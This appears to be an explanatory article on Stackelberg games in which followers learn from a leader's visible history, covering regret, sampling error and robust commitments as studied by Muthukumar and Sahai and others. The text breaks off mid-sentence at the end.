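# How a leader can shape its visible history to influence followers who learn from it

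## Leaders with a visible past and followers who learn from it

In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower then chooses its own action in response. In the textbook version, the follower knows the leader's strategy exactly. Real followers usually know only the leader's past actions and infer from them what it will do next. A leader that understands this can choose its current action partly for its effect on later followers. Work on this problem comes from game theory, the economics of reputation, and online learning, the branch of computer science that studies how to make repeated decisions without knowing what comes next. Computer scientists often call the leader the "optimizer" and the follower the "learner".

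One driver in Austin goes first at stop signs even when it isn't her turn, because she knows that Waymo's self-driving taxis will stop for her, according to InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos. It’s Not Just Her*. She has learned from the cars' past behavior, and she delays them by acting on it. Waymo has confirmed that it reprogrammed its cars to drive more assertively, according to electrive's *Waymo’s driving style takes a turn towards more aggressive* (2025). Waymo said it did this because overly passive cars can disrupt traffic, so it is only a guess that people like the Austin driver contributed to the change.

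Karabag, Smith and colleagues (2023) assign payoffs to a similar encounter in *When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?* A car has the right of way and a pedestrian stands at the kerb. The car earns 2 if it proceeds while the pedestrian waits, 0 if it stops, and −8 if it proceeds and has to brake hard because the pedestrian crosses. The pedestrian earns 2 by waiting for a car that stops and 0 by waiting for one that drives on. Crossing straight away earns 1 whatever the car does, since it risks a fine for jaywalking. If the car stops in a share p of encounters, waiting earns 2p on average, so a pedestrian who knows p waits whenever p is above one half. The car's best policy is to stop just over half the time, which earns it about 1 per encounter, whereas a car that always stops earns 0.

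In this model a record of stopping makes people wait, but in Austin it makes someone barge in, because the pedestrian and the driver want different things from the same car. So we can't say what an agent should do when others learn from its record until we know what those others want, what they can see and how they learn.

### A patrol boat and a smuggler

A small invented game illustrates the terms. Each night a coastguard boat patrols either the north channel or the south channel, and a smuggler runs goods through one of them or stays in port. Northern patrols burn a lot of fuel, a seizure in the south is lucrative, and an unopposed landing in the north does serious harm. The first number in each cell is the boat's payoff and the second is the smuggler's.

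| | Run north | Run south | Stay in port |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Patrol north** | 1, −4 | −1, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Patrol south** | −5, 2 | 7, −4 | 3, 0 |

The boat is the leader and the smuggler is the follower. The leader's payoffs form a matrix A, where $A_{ij}$ is what the leader earns when it plays action i and the follower plays action j. The follower's payoffs form a matrix B. A mixed strategy x is a probability distribution over actions from which a player draws its move. The boat's mixed strategy is determined by a single number p, the probability of going north.

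A best response is the action that gives a player the highest average payoff against a given strategy of the other player. Against p, the smuggler earns $2-6p$ on average by running north, $6p-4$ by running south, and 0 by staying in port. So the smuggler runs north when p is below 1/3, stays in port when p is between 1/3 and 2/3, and runs south when p is above 2/3. Each of these intervals is a best-response region, the set of leader strategies to which one follower action is the best response.

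The Stackelberg value V is the most the leader can earn per round by committing to one mixed strategy that the follower knows exactly and best-responds to:

$$V=\max_{x,\,j}\ \sum_i x_i A_{ij}\quad\text{subject to } j \text{ being a best response to } x.$$

In the region where the smuggler stays in port, the boat earns $3(1-p)$. This is highest at the region's lowest $p$, $1/3$, where the boat earns 2. It can earn at most $5/3$ in the other regions, so $V = 2$.

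At exactly 1/3, though, the smuggler is indifferent between staying in port and running north. The definition breaks such ties in the leader's favour. Muthukumar and Sahai (2019), in *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation*, note that this convention ensures that the maximum exists, and they take the need for it as a hint of fragility. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) cautions that the convention is part of the benchmark and implies nothing about how an actual learning algorithm behaves at a tie.

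Commitment makes the boat's payoff six times as large in this game. Without it, the natural prediction is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of mixed strategies in which neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy. The boat still goes north one night in three, but the smuggler also runs north one night in three instead of staying home, and the boat earns 1/3. With commitment, the smuggler knows the same patrol schedule and stays in port.

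### What the follower sees

The fullest record is a list of the leader's past actions. In Muthukumar and Sahai's model, the leader draws N actions independently from a fixed mixed strategy, and the follower sees all of them before it responds. One example is an attacker who watches a limited number of patrols before choosing a target. Many followers keep only the frequency of each action, such as a patrol going north on 12 nights out of 30. This discards no useful information if the leader draws every action from the same distribution, but it can discard a great deal if the leader changes over time.

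A follower may also see the leader's actions without seeing what drives them. Karabag and colleagues give the example of a car that decides whether to stop for a pedestrian by a strict rule based on the exact distance between them. A pedestrian who can't judge the distance that precisely sees a car that sometimes stops and sometimes doesn't, and may as well treat its behavior as a mixed strategy.

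Other followers never see the leader's actions, only their own payoffs. With full feedback, a follower learns after each round what payoff each of its actions would have earned. With "bandit" feedback (named after slot machines), it learns only the payoff of the action it chose. Advertisers are a typical example. Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017), in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, point out that search engines rarely publish the formulas they use to set minimum prices from past bids, so a bidder has to learn from what each bid wins and costs. Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos (2026), in *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games*, study a follower that has full feedback on its own payoffs and spending but never sees the leader's actions or payoffs. They show that this matters because two leader actions can look identical to the follower and still be worth very different amounts to the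 leader.

### How the follower learns

The simplest rule is to best-respond to the observed frequencies, which game theorists call fictitious play. The follower adds up what each action j would have earned so far,

$$U_j(t)=\sum_{s=1}^{t}B_{i_s j},$$

where $i_s$ is the leader's action in round s, and plays the action with the highest total. Computer scientists know nearly the same rule as "follow the leader", where "leader" unhelpfully means the action that is ahead.

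Fictitious play can do badly because it is easy to predict. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) proves that this problem affects every deterministic rule. An opponent who can compute the follower's next action sets the payoff of that action to 0 and the payoff of every other action to 1. The follower then gets 0 in every round, although at least one of its actions would have given it 1 in at least half of them. A follower therefore has to randomise to have a guarantee against every possible sequence.

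Multiplicative weights, also called exponential weights or Hedge, does so by giving better odds to actions with better totals. With payoffs shifted to lie between 0 and some maximum h, the follower plays action j with probability proportional to

$$(1+\varepsilon)^{U_j/h}.$$

With ε = 1 and payoffs of 0 or 1, an action's weight doubles each time its payoff is 1. A smaller ε makes the follower steadier and slower to learn. Under bandit feedback, a variant called Exp3 fills in the missing payoffs with estimates. It divides the payoff it received by the probability with which it chose that action, and enters 0 for the other actions. These estimates are noisy but correct on average. Exp3 also keeps trying every action occasionally.

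A Bayesian follower works differently. It begins with a prior, a probability for each strategy or type that the leader might have, and multiplies each by the probability of the observed record under that type:

$$P(x\mid i_1,\dots,i_N)\ \propto\ P(x)\prod_{s=1}^{N}x_{i_s}.$$

It then best-responds to its updated beliefs. The prior can change the response even when the record is the same. Suppose the smuggler has seen one northern patrol in four nights. Under fictitious play, it takes the observed frequency, 1/4, as the probability of a northern patrol and runs north. If it instead starts with a prior that gives even odds to the boat going north a quarter of the time or half the time, then after the same four nights it puts about 37 percent on "half the time", expects a northern patrol with probability 0.34, and stays in port. Karabag and colleagues also consider a cruder version of this follower,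 a pedestrian who labels each driver aggressive or defensive, whichever fits the record better, and acts as if the label were certain.

### Regret, swap regret and mean-based rules

Most guarantees for learning rules use the notion of regret, which is how much more the best single action would have earned a follower over the whole history. Over a horizon of T rounds, with $j_t$ the follower's action in round t,

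$$\text{Regret}=\max_{j}\sum_{t=1}^{T}B_{i_t j}-\sum_{t=1}^{T}B_{i_t j_t}.$$

A rule is "no-regret" if the expected value of this quantity grows more slowly than T whatever the leader does, so that regret per round approaches zero. Multiplicative weights is a no-regret rule, and Hartline bounds its per-round regret by $2h\sqrt{\ln n/T}$, where n is the number of the follower's actions, if the follower tunes ε to the horizon.

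Swap regret is more demanding. It is how much more the follower would have earned by replacing every use of each action with some other action, chosen separately for each. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, write it as a maximum over all functions π that map actions to replacements:

$$\text{Swap regret}=\max_{\pi}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(B_{i_t\,\pi(j_t)}-B_{i_t j_t}\right).$$

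The two can differ greatly. Suppose the boat patrols north for 100 nights and then south for 200, against a smuggler who uses fictitious play and happens to run south on the first night. The share of northern patrols starts at 1 and drops to 2/3 by night 150. The smuggler runs south through that night, earning 2 on each of the first 100 nights and losing 4 on each of the next 50, for a total of zero. From night 151 the share is between 2/3 and 1/3, so the smuggler stays in port and earns nothing through night 300.

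The smuggler's total is 0. Running north every night or staying in port every night would also have earned 0, and running south every night would have earned −600, so the smuggler has no regret. But the boat was in the south on all 150 nights the smuggler spent in port, and running north on those nights instead would have earned 300. The smuggler's swap regret is therefore 300, an average of one point per night over all the nights.

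A mean-based follower is one that almost always plays an action whose total payoff against the past is at or near the highest. Braverman and colleagues introduced the definition. A rule is γ-mean-based if, whenever

$$U_j(t)<U_{j'}(t)-\gamma T$$

for some other action j′, it plays j with probability at most γ in that round. It is mean-based if it meets the condition with a γ that goes to zero as T grows. Standard versions of multiplicative weights and Exp3 are mean-based. Fictitious play is too, even though it isn't no-regret. What these rules share is that the running totals are practically all a leader needs in order to predict the next move.

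A learning rule is manipulable if, in some game, a leader playing against it can earn more than the Stackelberg value by an amount per round that does not shrink to zero as T grows.

### Three ways to gain from a record

A leader can gain from being misread by chance. Suppose the boat goes north only one night in five and the smuggler has watched five nights. About a quarter of the time, those five nights will include two or three northern patrols. The smuggler then overestimates the danger and stays in port, and the boat earns 2.4 on average, more than the Stackelberg value of 2. But in nearly three samples out of four, the smuggler sees one northern patrol or none and runs north, leaving the boat with −3.8. This kind of luck requires a small N, because a long sample from a fixed strategy is rarely misleading. Researchers on security games had already simulated attackers with limited observations.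 Muthukumar and Sahai then asked what can be proved for a finite N about which fixed strategy a leader should use and how much the leader can gain from being misread.

A follower who comes to believe the leader over time is not making an error. If the boat goes north on 40 percent of nights and keeps to it, the smuggler's estimate settles near the truth and the boat earns 1.8 a night, far above the 1/3 of the Nash equilibrium. The boat needs patience, since the early nights may go badly while the record is short. Economists have studied this as reputation, starting from the chain-store problem, in which an established firm fights entrants, even though tolerating them would be cheaper, because later entrants are watching.

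The boat can also change its play once it has taught the smuggler what to expect, as it did over the 300 nights above. It loses 1 a night for the first 100 nights, earns 7 a night for the next 50, while the smuggler keeps running south into it, and then earns 3 a night for 150 nights while the smuggler sits in port. Its total is 700, or 2.33 a night, compared with the 2 a night that the best fixed strategy could earn against a smuggler who knew it. The smuggler has seen everything and sampling luck plays no part, but the smuggler wrongly treats the 300 nights as draws from one distribution when they came from two. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* describes the general mechanism as a state added to a static game, where each leader action yields an immediate payoff and also changes the follower's accumulated experience, and so its later responses.

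Braverman and colleagues were the first to ask how a leader should exploit a follower who learns from past play. They studied a seller facing a single buyer who chooses bids with a no-regret rule. Deng and colleagues extended the question to general two-player games. Both settings have a long horizon, so chance errors average out and the main question is whether the leader can do better by changing strategy than by keeping to one. Muthukumar and Sahai fix the leader's strategy, which rules out any gain from switching, and give the follower only a short sample of play.

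### Why this is not data poisoning

In data poisoning, an outsider slips false or doctored records into the data from which a system learns. The remedy is to check where the data came from and remove the forgeries. That would not have helped the smuggler, because all 300 entries in its log accurately record real patrols. The error came when the smuggler used the log to predict what would happen the next night.

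A leader must also carry out the actions in its history and take whatever payoff they bring, whereas a forger never has to carry out the actions its records describe. In its first 100 nights, the boat earns 300 points less than the Stackelberg value would give it, and the plan works only because it earns 400 points more than that value over the next 200 nights. The seller in Braverman and colleagues' auction also accepts early losses. It gives the item away early on to draw the buyer into high bids, then charges very high prices near the end. If the buyer stopped bidding halfway through, the seller would never recover the money it gave up on the early sales.

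## Why the best announced strategy fails when followers see only a sample

The Stackelberg value assumes a follower who knows the leader's mixed strategy exactly. In Muthukumar and Sahai's model, the follower has only N independent draws from one fixed strategy x. It takes the observed frequencies $\hat x_N$ for the truth and plays the best response to them, $j^*(\hat x_N)$, as in fictitious play. The leader's expected payoff is then

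$$f_N(x)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i x_i\,A_{i\,j^*(\hat x_N)}\Big],$$

where the average runs over all the samples the follower might have seen. The leader's actual strategy determines what each response is worth, but the sample determines which response the leader gets. With a follower who knows x exactly, the payoff is $f_\infty(x)$, and the highest value of $f_\infty$ is the Stackelberg value V.

$f_N$ is the payoff from a single response made after N observations, and it excludes the payoffs from the N earlier rounds. This suits an attacker who watches 50 patrols and then strikes once. Karabag and colleagues study the same kind of follower but add up the leader's payoffs from the second encounter onwards, so the early encounters, when the follower has seen almost nothing, count as much as the later ones.

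The leader in Muthukumar and Sahai's model knows the follower's payoffs, while the follower knows nothing about the leader's. The follower also assumes that every action came from the same distribution. Muthukumar and Sahai acknowledge that this assumption is a simplification, since a follower who has seen only a few rounds might do better to consider that the leader may be playing its Nash equilibrium strategy.

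### A guard with two targets

A simple example of this failure closely follows one in *Lazy Defenders Are Almost Optimal Against Diligent Attackers* (Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia, 2014). A guard can protect one of two targets. The guard gains 1 if it catches an attacker at target 1 and loses 1 if it loses target 2. The attacker gains 1 by attacking either target when it is unguarded.

| | Attack target 1 | Attack target 2 |
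|---|---|---|
| **Guard target 1** | 1, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Guard target 2** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

If the guard protects target 1 with probability p, it earns p when the attacker chooses target 1 and −p when the attacker chooses target 2. An attacker who knows p chooses target 1 when p is below one half, and also at exactly one half, because ties are conventionally broken in the guard's favor. The guard's payoff against this attacker, $f_\infty(p)$, therefore rises to 0.5 at p = 1/2, then drops to just under −0.5 and keeps falling.

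The guard wants to be at target 1 as often as it can without driving the attacker to target 2. Its best announced strategy is p = 1/2, and V is 0.5.

Suppose the attacker now estimates p from an odd number of observations. Half of all possible samples show the guard at target 1 more than half the time, and after any of these the attacker goes to target 2. The guard earns 0.5 half the time and −0.5 the other half, for an average of 0. Muthukumar and Sahai give this figure for every finite N, but it is exact only for odd N, the only case Blum and colleagues consider. When N is even, the sample can split evenly, and the attacker then breaks the tie in the guard's favor. This raises the guard's average payoff by half the probability of an even split, to 0.25 at N = 2 and about 0.04 at N = 100. The gain shrinks towards zero as N grows, so in the limit the guard still loses the whole value of its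 commitment.

More data doesn't help the guard. After 10,001 observations, the attacker's estimate is usually within about half a percentage point of the truth. But the true strategy is exactly on the line between the two responses, so even a tiny error puts the estimate on the wrong side about half the time. The error hurts only the guard, because at p = 1/2 both targets give the attacker the same payoff.

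A guard who alternated strictly between the targets would avoid these fluctuations, since the count would be even after every second shift. Muthukumar and Sahai raise the possibility that a leader might play less randomly to be easier to learn from, but they warn that the leader could start to look predictable. An attacker who noticed the alternation would know where the guard was going next.

### When the loss persists

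Muthukumar and Sahai's Theorem 1 extends the example to any game in which the leader has two actions and the follower has finitely many. Let p\* be the probability of the leader's first action in its best announced strategy. The theorem assumes that p\* lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the commitment is mixed, and that the leader's payoff $f_\infty$ jumps at p\*. Under these conditions, $f_N(p^*)$ is below V for every N beyond some threshold, and so is its limit. Their proof shows that the loss in the limit is at least half the size of the jump.

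The proof compares two kinds of misreading. Just across the boundary from p\* lies the region of another response, which pays the leader V − J, where J is the size of the jump. Let $P_{\text{near}}$ be the probability that the sample lands in that region. Let $P_{\text{far}}$ be the probability that it lands somewhere more distant, where the leader might be lucky and earn as much as M, the largest payoff in its matrix. Then

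$$V-f_N(p^*)\ \ge\ J\,P_{\text{near}}-(M-V)\,P_{\text{far}}.$$

Muthukumar and Sahai bound $P_{\text{near}}$ with the Berry–Esseen theorem, a version of the central limit theorem in which the distribution of a sample average differs from a normal curve by at most a constant divided by √N. The normal curve is centred on p\*, with half its area on each side. As N grows, the curve narrows until nearly all of the half on the wrong side falls within the neighbouring region, so $P_{\text{near}}$ approaches one half.

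A distant misreading occurs only if the sample frequency is off by at least some fixed distance $d$. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of an error that large in a given direction is at most $e^{-2Nd^2}$, so $P_{\text{far}}$ shrinks exponentially in $N$. Any benefit from lucky misreadings therefore disappears as $N$ grows, while the damage at the boundary remains.

Short samples can still help the leader. Muthukumar and Sahai add a third response to a game much like the guard's. The follower chooses it when the leader's first action makes up at least 5/7 of the sample, and at p = 1/2 it gives the leader a payoff of 1. With four observations, the leader's expected payoff from p = 1/2 is about 0.66, above the Stackelberg value of 0.5. With eight or more observations, it is below 0.5, and it falls towards 0.25 as the sample grows.

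The coastguard boat does even worse. Its best announced schedule sends it north one night in three, which earns 2 a night if the smuggler stays in port and −3 if the smuggler runs north. A smuggler who has watched 30 nights runs north after seeing fewer than ten northern patrols, which happens about 43 percent of the time. The boat's expected payoff is then about −0.16, compared with 1/3 if it made no commitment, and it approaches −0.5 as the sample grows.

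The car that stops just over half the time has a similar problem. Karabag and colleagues calculate that it earns about −1.5 in its second encounter, compared with about 1 if the pedestrian knew its policy. About half the time, the pedestrian has seen it drive on once, so he crosses. This car's policy is slightly inside the desired region, so the theorem doesn't apply and enough data will eventually fix the problem, but that can take a long time. If the car stops in 51 percent of encounters, a pedestrian needs to see roughly 6,800 of them to have a 95 percent chance of judging correctly that it stops more often than not.

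These games are typical in one respect, because a leader's best commitment usually lies on a boundary between regions where the follower has different best responses. Within each region, the leader's payoff is linear in its strategy, so it is highest at a corner. Unless that corner is a pure strategy, another response is normally just as good for the follower there. Muthukumar and Sahai prove the theorem only for two leader actions but say that the argument extends to more. They also simulated security games with random payoffs, in which a defender could protect one of five targets. The best announced strategy performed badly on average and, they report, in most of the individual games.

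### Which commitments escape

A pure commitment can't be misread in this model. If the leader always takes the same action, every sample matches its strategy exactly, and one observation is enough. Karabag and colleagues extend this idea to strategies that are only partly random. They measure randomness by

$$\nu(x)=\sqrt{\sum_i x_i(1-x_i)},$$

which is zero for a pure strategy, and show that for several types of follower the leader's loss from being misread is at most proportional to ν(x)/√k after k observations. But being easy to read is not the same as doing well. A car that always stops is perfectly predictable and earns nothing.

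Their bound shrinks to zero as k grows, which is consistent with Theorem 1 because the two results involve followers that differ in how sharply they switch between actions. One of the followers in Karabag and colleagues' model chooses each action with a probability that rises smoothly with its estimated payoff, so a small error in the estimate changes its behaviour only slightly. If the attacker in the guard's game behaved this way, it would choose each target with equal probability at p = 1/2, even if it knew p exactly. Sampling would then cause the guard no loss, but only because the guard would already earn 0 with full information.

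In a zero-sum game, whatever the follower gains, the leader loses, so the follower's best response is the worst one for the leader. Blum and colleagues show that a follower who misreads the best announced strategy leaves the leader with at least V. The leader's payoff also doesn't jump at the boundary where the follower's best response changes, because the follower is indifferent between the two responses there, so they are worth the same to the leader.

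Blum and colleagues note that many deployed security systems use zero-sum payoffs, including one for patrolling American ports and another for checking transit fares. They conclude that designers of these systems may not need to worry about attackers with limited observations. This is reassuring only if real attackers want exactly the opposite of what the defender wants. An attacker who prefers a famous target to one whose loss would hurt the defender more isn't playing a zero-sum game, even if the software assumes so.

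### The older dispute over noisy observation

Economists had argued about a related problem since the 1990s. Bagwell (1995) concluded in *Commitment and observability in games* that a leader loses the advantage of moving first if the follower observes its action with even slight noise.

A game in Huck and Müller's *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (1998) shows how this can happen. Its payoffs resemble those of two competing firms. The leader either expands or holds back, and the follower either yields or competes.

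| | Yield | Compete |
|---|---|---|
| **Expand** | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| **Hold back** | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

The leader earns more by holding back, whatever the follower does. So if the two firms choose at the same time, the leader holds back, the follower competes, and the leader earns 3.20. If the follower sees the leader's choice perfectly, the leader can expand, the follower yields, and the leader earns 4.80.

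Suppose instead that the follower receives a signal of the leader's choice that is wrong 1 percent of the time. A follower who is certain that the leader expands will yield even when the signal shows the leader holding back, because it attributes the signal to error. But then the leader can hold back, knowing the follower will still yield, and get 6.40, so the follower was wrong to be certain. The only pure equilibrium (one in which neither side randomises) gives the leader 3.20. Bagwell proved that if the follower always has a single best response, the noisy game has exactly the same pure equilibria as the game in which both players move at once.

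Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this conclusion depends on ignoring mixed strategies. They showed that Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the Stackelberg outcome when the noise is small. In Huck and Müller's version with 1 percent noise, the leader expands 99 percent of the time. A signal that the leader is holding back is then just as likely to be true as false, so the follower can't dismiss it as noise and competes about half the time after seeing one. This deters the leader from holding back more often, and the leader earns about 4.78.

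The game also has another mixed equilibrium, close to the bad outcome for the leader, so we can't infer how people will play just because a good one exists. Van Damme and Hurkens offered a theory of equilibrium selection that picks the good one. Huck and Müller had economics students play the game, with 20 leaders at each noise level. With 1 percent noise, 13 leaders expanded in the first round and 19 in the fifth. With 10 percent noise, the number rose from 7 to 14. Play moved away from Bagwell's prediction, though the experiment lasted only five rounds.

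Bagwell's leader and Muthukumar and Sahai's leader lose their advantage for nearly opposite reasons. Bagwell's follower knows the leader's payoffs and is so sure of what the leader will do that it ignores the evidence. The follower in the sampling model knows nothing about the leader's payoffs and relies entirely on the evidence. As a result, pure commitment fails in Bagwell's game unless the leader adds a little randomness, whereas in the sampling model pure commitment is safe and randomness is what loses the leader its advantage.

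Later work on Bagwell's side of the problem also found that the value of commitment depends on the details of the model. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, showed that in almost all games, with any number of players, at least one outcome of the noiseless game survives small amounts of noise, at least approximately. *The Fragility of Commitment* replaced the noise with a small cost of looking. In many standard games, the leader then gets the same equilibrium payoff as if nobody could observe its move, although the value of commitment returns if the players are less than fully rational. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, let the follower in a contest pay for a more accurate signal and found a mixed equilibrium that preserves the full value of commitment.

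## Choosing a fixed strategy that survives partial observation

The guard loses its whole advantage because p = 1/2 lies on the boundary between the attacker's two responses. If the guard protects target 1 a little less often, most samples fall on the side where the attacker responds as the guard intends. Muthukumar and Sahai generalize this idea to construct a robust commitment, a fixed mixed strategy far enough inside a best-response region that a sampled estimate of it still draws the intended response.

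The recipe starts from the best announced strategy. For each follower action j, the leader solves a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints that computers can solve quickly:

$$\max_x \sum_i x_iA_{ij}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i x_iB_{ij}\ \ge\ \sum_i x_iB_{ik}\ \text{ for every } k,\qquad x_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_i x_i=1.$$

The constraints confine x to the best-response region of action j. The leader solves one program per follower action, and V is the highest optimal value among them. For the coastguard boat, V comes from the program for staying in port, and the ideal strategy, p = 1/3, lies on the lower edge of that action's best-response region. The leader then moves its strategy off the edge into the region, by a distance that shrinks as N grows.

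### How far to move

Moving inward costs the leader something even when the follower reads it correctly, because the ideal strategy was the best point in the region. Staying close to the edge risks a misreading. Muthukumar and Sahai bound the total loss by adding the two costs. If x\* is the ideal strategy, ε is the probability that the sample falls outside the intended region, and M and L are the largest and smallest payoffs in the leader's matrix, then

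$$V-f_N(x)\ \le\ 2M\,\lVert x-x^*\rVert_1+\varepsilon\,(V-L),$$

where $\lVert x-x^*\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute changes in the action probabilities.

In the guard's game we can calculate the loss exactly. The guard earns p if the attacker reads it correctly and −p if not, so

$$f_N(p)=p\,\big(1-2\Pr[\hat p_N>1/2]\big).$$

The best p for three sample sizes is as follows.

| Observations | Best p | Chance of a misreading | Guard's payoff | Payoff at p = 1/2 |
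|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.35 | 9.5% | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0.41 | 2.8% | 0.39 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.46 | 0.5% | 0.46 | 0.01 |

With 100 observations, the guard's payoff is about 0.11 below the Stackelberg value of 0.5. Moving inward accounts for about 0.09 of that loss, and misreadings for only 0.02. At p = 0.45, closer to the edge, the attacker would misread the guard 13 percent of the time and the guard's payoff would drop to 0.33. At p = 0.35, misreadings would almost disappear, but the guard could earn no more than 0.35.

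The typical error in a sampled frequency shrinks like 1/√N. The margin has to shrink slightly more slowly, because at the same rate it would always be the same number of standard errors wide, and the risk of a misreading would not fall to zero as N grows. In the guard's game, the best margin for large N is roughly $\tfrac12\sqrt{\ln N/N}$.

The coastguard boat gains even more from the same correction. Against a smuggler who has watched 30 nights, the ideal schedule earns about −0.16 a night, while going north half the time earns about 1.5. The smuggler still runs north after about 2 percent of samples, and the boat loses 2 each time. After another 5 percent, he overestimates the northern patrols and runs south, and the boat earns 3. If the smuggler has watched 300 nights, the boat can cut its northern patrols to 40 percent and earn almost 1.8.

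### Theorem 2 and games with more actions

Muthukumar and Sahai's Theorem 2 extends the argument to leaders with any number of actions. Let m be the dimension of the leader's problem. This is normally the number of leader actions, but in a security game it is the number of targets, even if the defender could choose among a vast number of patrol schedules. For any exponent α between 0 and 1/2, they construct a commitment $x_N$ with

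$$V-f_N(x_N)=\tilde O\!\left(\Big(\frac mN\Big)^{\alpha}+e^{-cN^{1-2\alpha}}\right).$$

The symbol Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors, and c is a positive constant that depends on the game. The first term is the loss from moving inward, and the second is the risk of a misreading. When α is close to 1/2, the first term shrinks almost as fast as 1/√N, but the second takes longer to become small.

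The theorem requires N to exceed a constant multiple of m, since a follower can't form a useful estimate of many probabilities from a few observations. It also requires the best-response region to have an interior. If the follower's intended action is optimal only when it ties with another, the leader can't adjust its strategy to make that action strictly better.

With two leader actions, the leader can move in only one direction. With more, the region is a polytope, a shape with flat sides, and the ideal strategy is usually at a corner. Sampling error can push the follower's estimate in any direction, so the leader has to stay away from several sides at once. Muthukumar and Sahai first change coordinates so that each side meeting at the corner has the equation $b_i\cdot y=1$. They then multiply the corner's coordinates by 1 − δ, which leaves the same slack, δ, for each of those sides.

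Around this new point they draw a Dikin ellipsoid, a tool from optimisation theory. It is an ellipsoid that stretches where the sides are far away and flattens where they are close, and it is guaranteed not to cross them. Here it consists of the points z with

$$\lVert \mathbf{B}(z-y)\rVert_2\le\delta,$$

where the rows of the matrix **B** are the vectors $b_i$. As long as the sampled estimate stays inside the ellipsoid, the follower prefers the intended action to those it was tied with at the corner. For a large enough sample, the probability of falling outside is at most $3e^{-N\delta^2/(25\lVert\mathbf B\rVert^2)}$, where $\lVert\mathbf B\rVert$ measures how much the matrix can stretch a vector. The leader also has to keep δ small enough for the ellipsoid to clear the region's more distant sides.

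A sharply pointed region makes the constants bad because a leader moving inward from a narrow corner gets away from the corner's sides only slowly. To get a distance d from both sides of a right-angled corner, the leader has to move about 1.4d. If the corner is only 10 degrees wide, it has to move about 11.5d, and its loss grows with the distance it moves. A thin region causes a related problem, since moving away from one side soon brings the leader close to another.

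The guarantee is much weaker than the actual performance at ordinary sample sizes. For the guard's game, the stated minimum is 640 observations. At 1,000 observations with α = 0.3, the construction sets p to 0.461, which is almost exactly optimal, but the bound on the chance of a misreading is above 100 percent, while the true chance is about 0.6 percent. With α = 0.45, which has a faster guaranteed rate in the long run, the guard would stay too close to the edge and earn only about 0.33. A leader with few actions should calculate its expected payoff directly instead of using the theorem to choose a margin.

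Muthukumar and Sahai did this for two small games by searching over all values of p. Their robust commitments came much closer to the best possible payoff than the theory predicted, even when N was small. They also proved that no fixed strategy can beat V by more than an amount that shrinks with N, so when N is large, a leader loses little by using the simple recipe. A robust commitment also doesn't depend on the follower breaking ties in the leader's favour, because the follower isn't indifferent at the chosen point.

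### Random security games

Muthukumar and Sahai also tested the recipe on the random five-target security games in which the best announced strategies had performed badly. For each target, they drew each side's reward uniformly between 0 and 1 and its penalty uniformly between −1 and 0. The defender gets its reward if the attacker chooses a protected target, and the attacker gets its reward if it chooses an unprotected one.

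The robust commitments earned far more on average than the best announced strategies, even with very large samples. Their shortfall from V shrank at about the 1/√N rate expected from the theory. The simulated attackers followed the model exactly, though, so the results support the calculation but aren't evidence of whether real attackers behave this way.

### Earlier corrections for limited surveillance

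Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010), in *Robust Solutions to Stackelberg Games*, had already tried to allow for an attacker who doesn't know the defender's strategy. Their attacker starts by assuming that every defender action is equally likely and adjusts only partway towards the truth, which psychologists call anchoring. Muthukumar and Sahai report that the method brought significant gains in extensive experiments but point out that it doesn't model random samples. The method shifts the attacker's belief by a fixed amount, so the defender can still predict the response with certainty.

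The two models can lead to opposite corrections. Suppose the smuggler gives a weight of 0.2 to even odds and 0.8 to the boat's true schedule. If the boat goes north on 7 nights in 24, or about 29 percent, he believes the figure is 1/3 and stays in port. The boat then earns 2.125, more than V. The boat should therefore go north less often than in the ideal schedule if the smuggler anchors on even odds, but more often if he relies on a sample. If the boat corrects for anchoring but the smuggler has counted patrols for 30 nights, the boat loses more than 1 a night.

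*Security Games with Limited Surveillance* (An, Kempe and colleagues, 2012) comes closer to the sampling problem. Its attacker has a prior over the defender's strategies and updates it after each observed action. According to Muthukumar and Sahai, the paper uses heuristic algorithms to search for the defender's best strategy. In its simulations, the defender could sometimes earn more than the Stackelberg value. Finding the exact optimum is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. The robust commitment avoids this search because it requires only a small adjustment after the linear programs. But it assumes a follower with no prior, so its proof doesn't cover the Bayesian attacker.

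### The cost of being hard to read

Karabag and colleagues measure how much a leader loses with a given strategy by its "inferability gap", the difference between what the strategy earns against a follower who knows it and what it earns in encounter k against a follower who has seen the k − 1 previous actions. The version that IEEE Transactions on Automatic Control accepted in 2025 compares this approach with Muthukumar and Sahai's. It also adds a measure of how random the leader's strategy is, several other types of follower, and a lower bound on the number of encounters needed.

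For a follower who best-responds to the observed frequencies, the bound has a short proof. The expected squared error of those frequencies is $\nu(x)^2/(k-1)$, where ν is the measure of randomness introduced earlier. Let d(x) be the distance from the leader's strategy to the nearest boundary. The follower can choose the wrong response only if its error is at least that large, and by Markov's inequality (the chance that a non-negative quantity reaches d is at most its average divided by d),

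$$\Pr[\text{misreading}]\ \le\ \frac{\nu(x)}{d(x)\sqrt{k-1}}.$$

If we scale the leader's payoffs to a range of 1, the inferability gap can't exceed this probability. A leader can reduce this bound by playing less randomly or by moving away from the boundary.

The bound is loose. For the guard at p = 0.41 after 100 observations, it allows a 55 percent chance of a misreading, compared with a true chance of about 3 percent. Karabag and colleagues give a sharper version that falls exponentially with k. It implies that the total loss stays below a fixed amount no matter how many encounters follow, provided the strategy isn't on a boundary. For followers whose choice probabilities change smoothly with their estimates, the corresponding bound is

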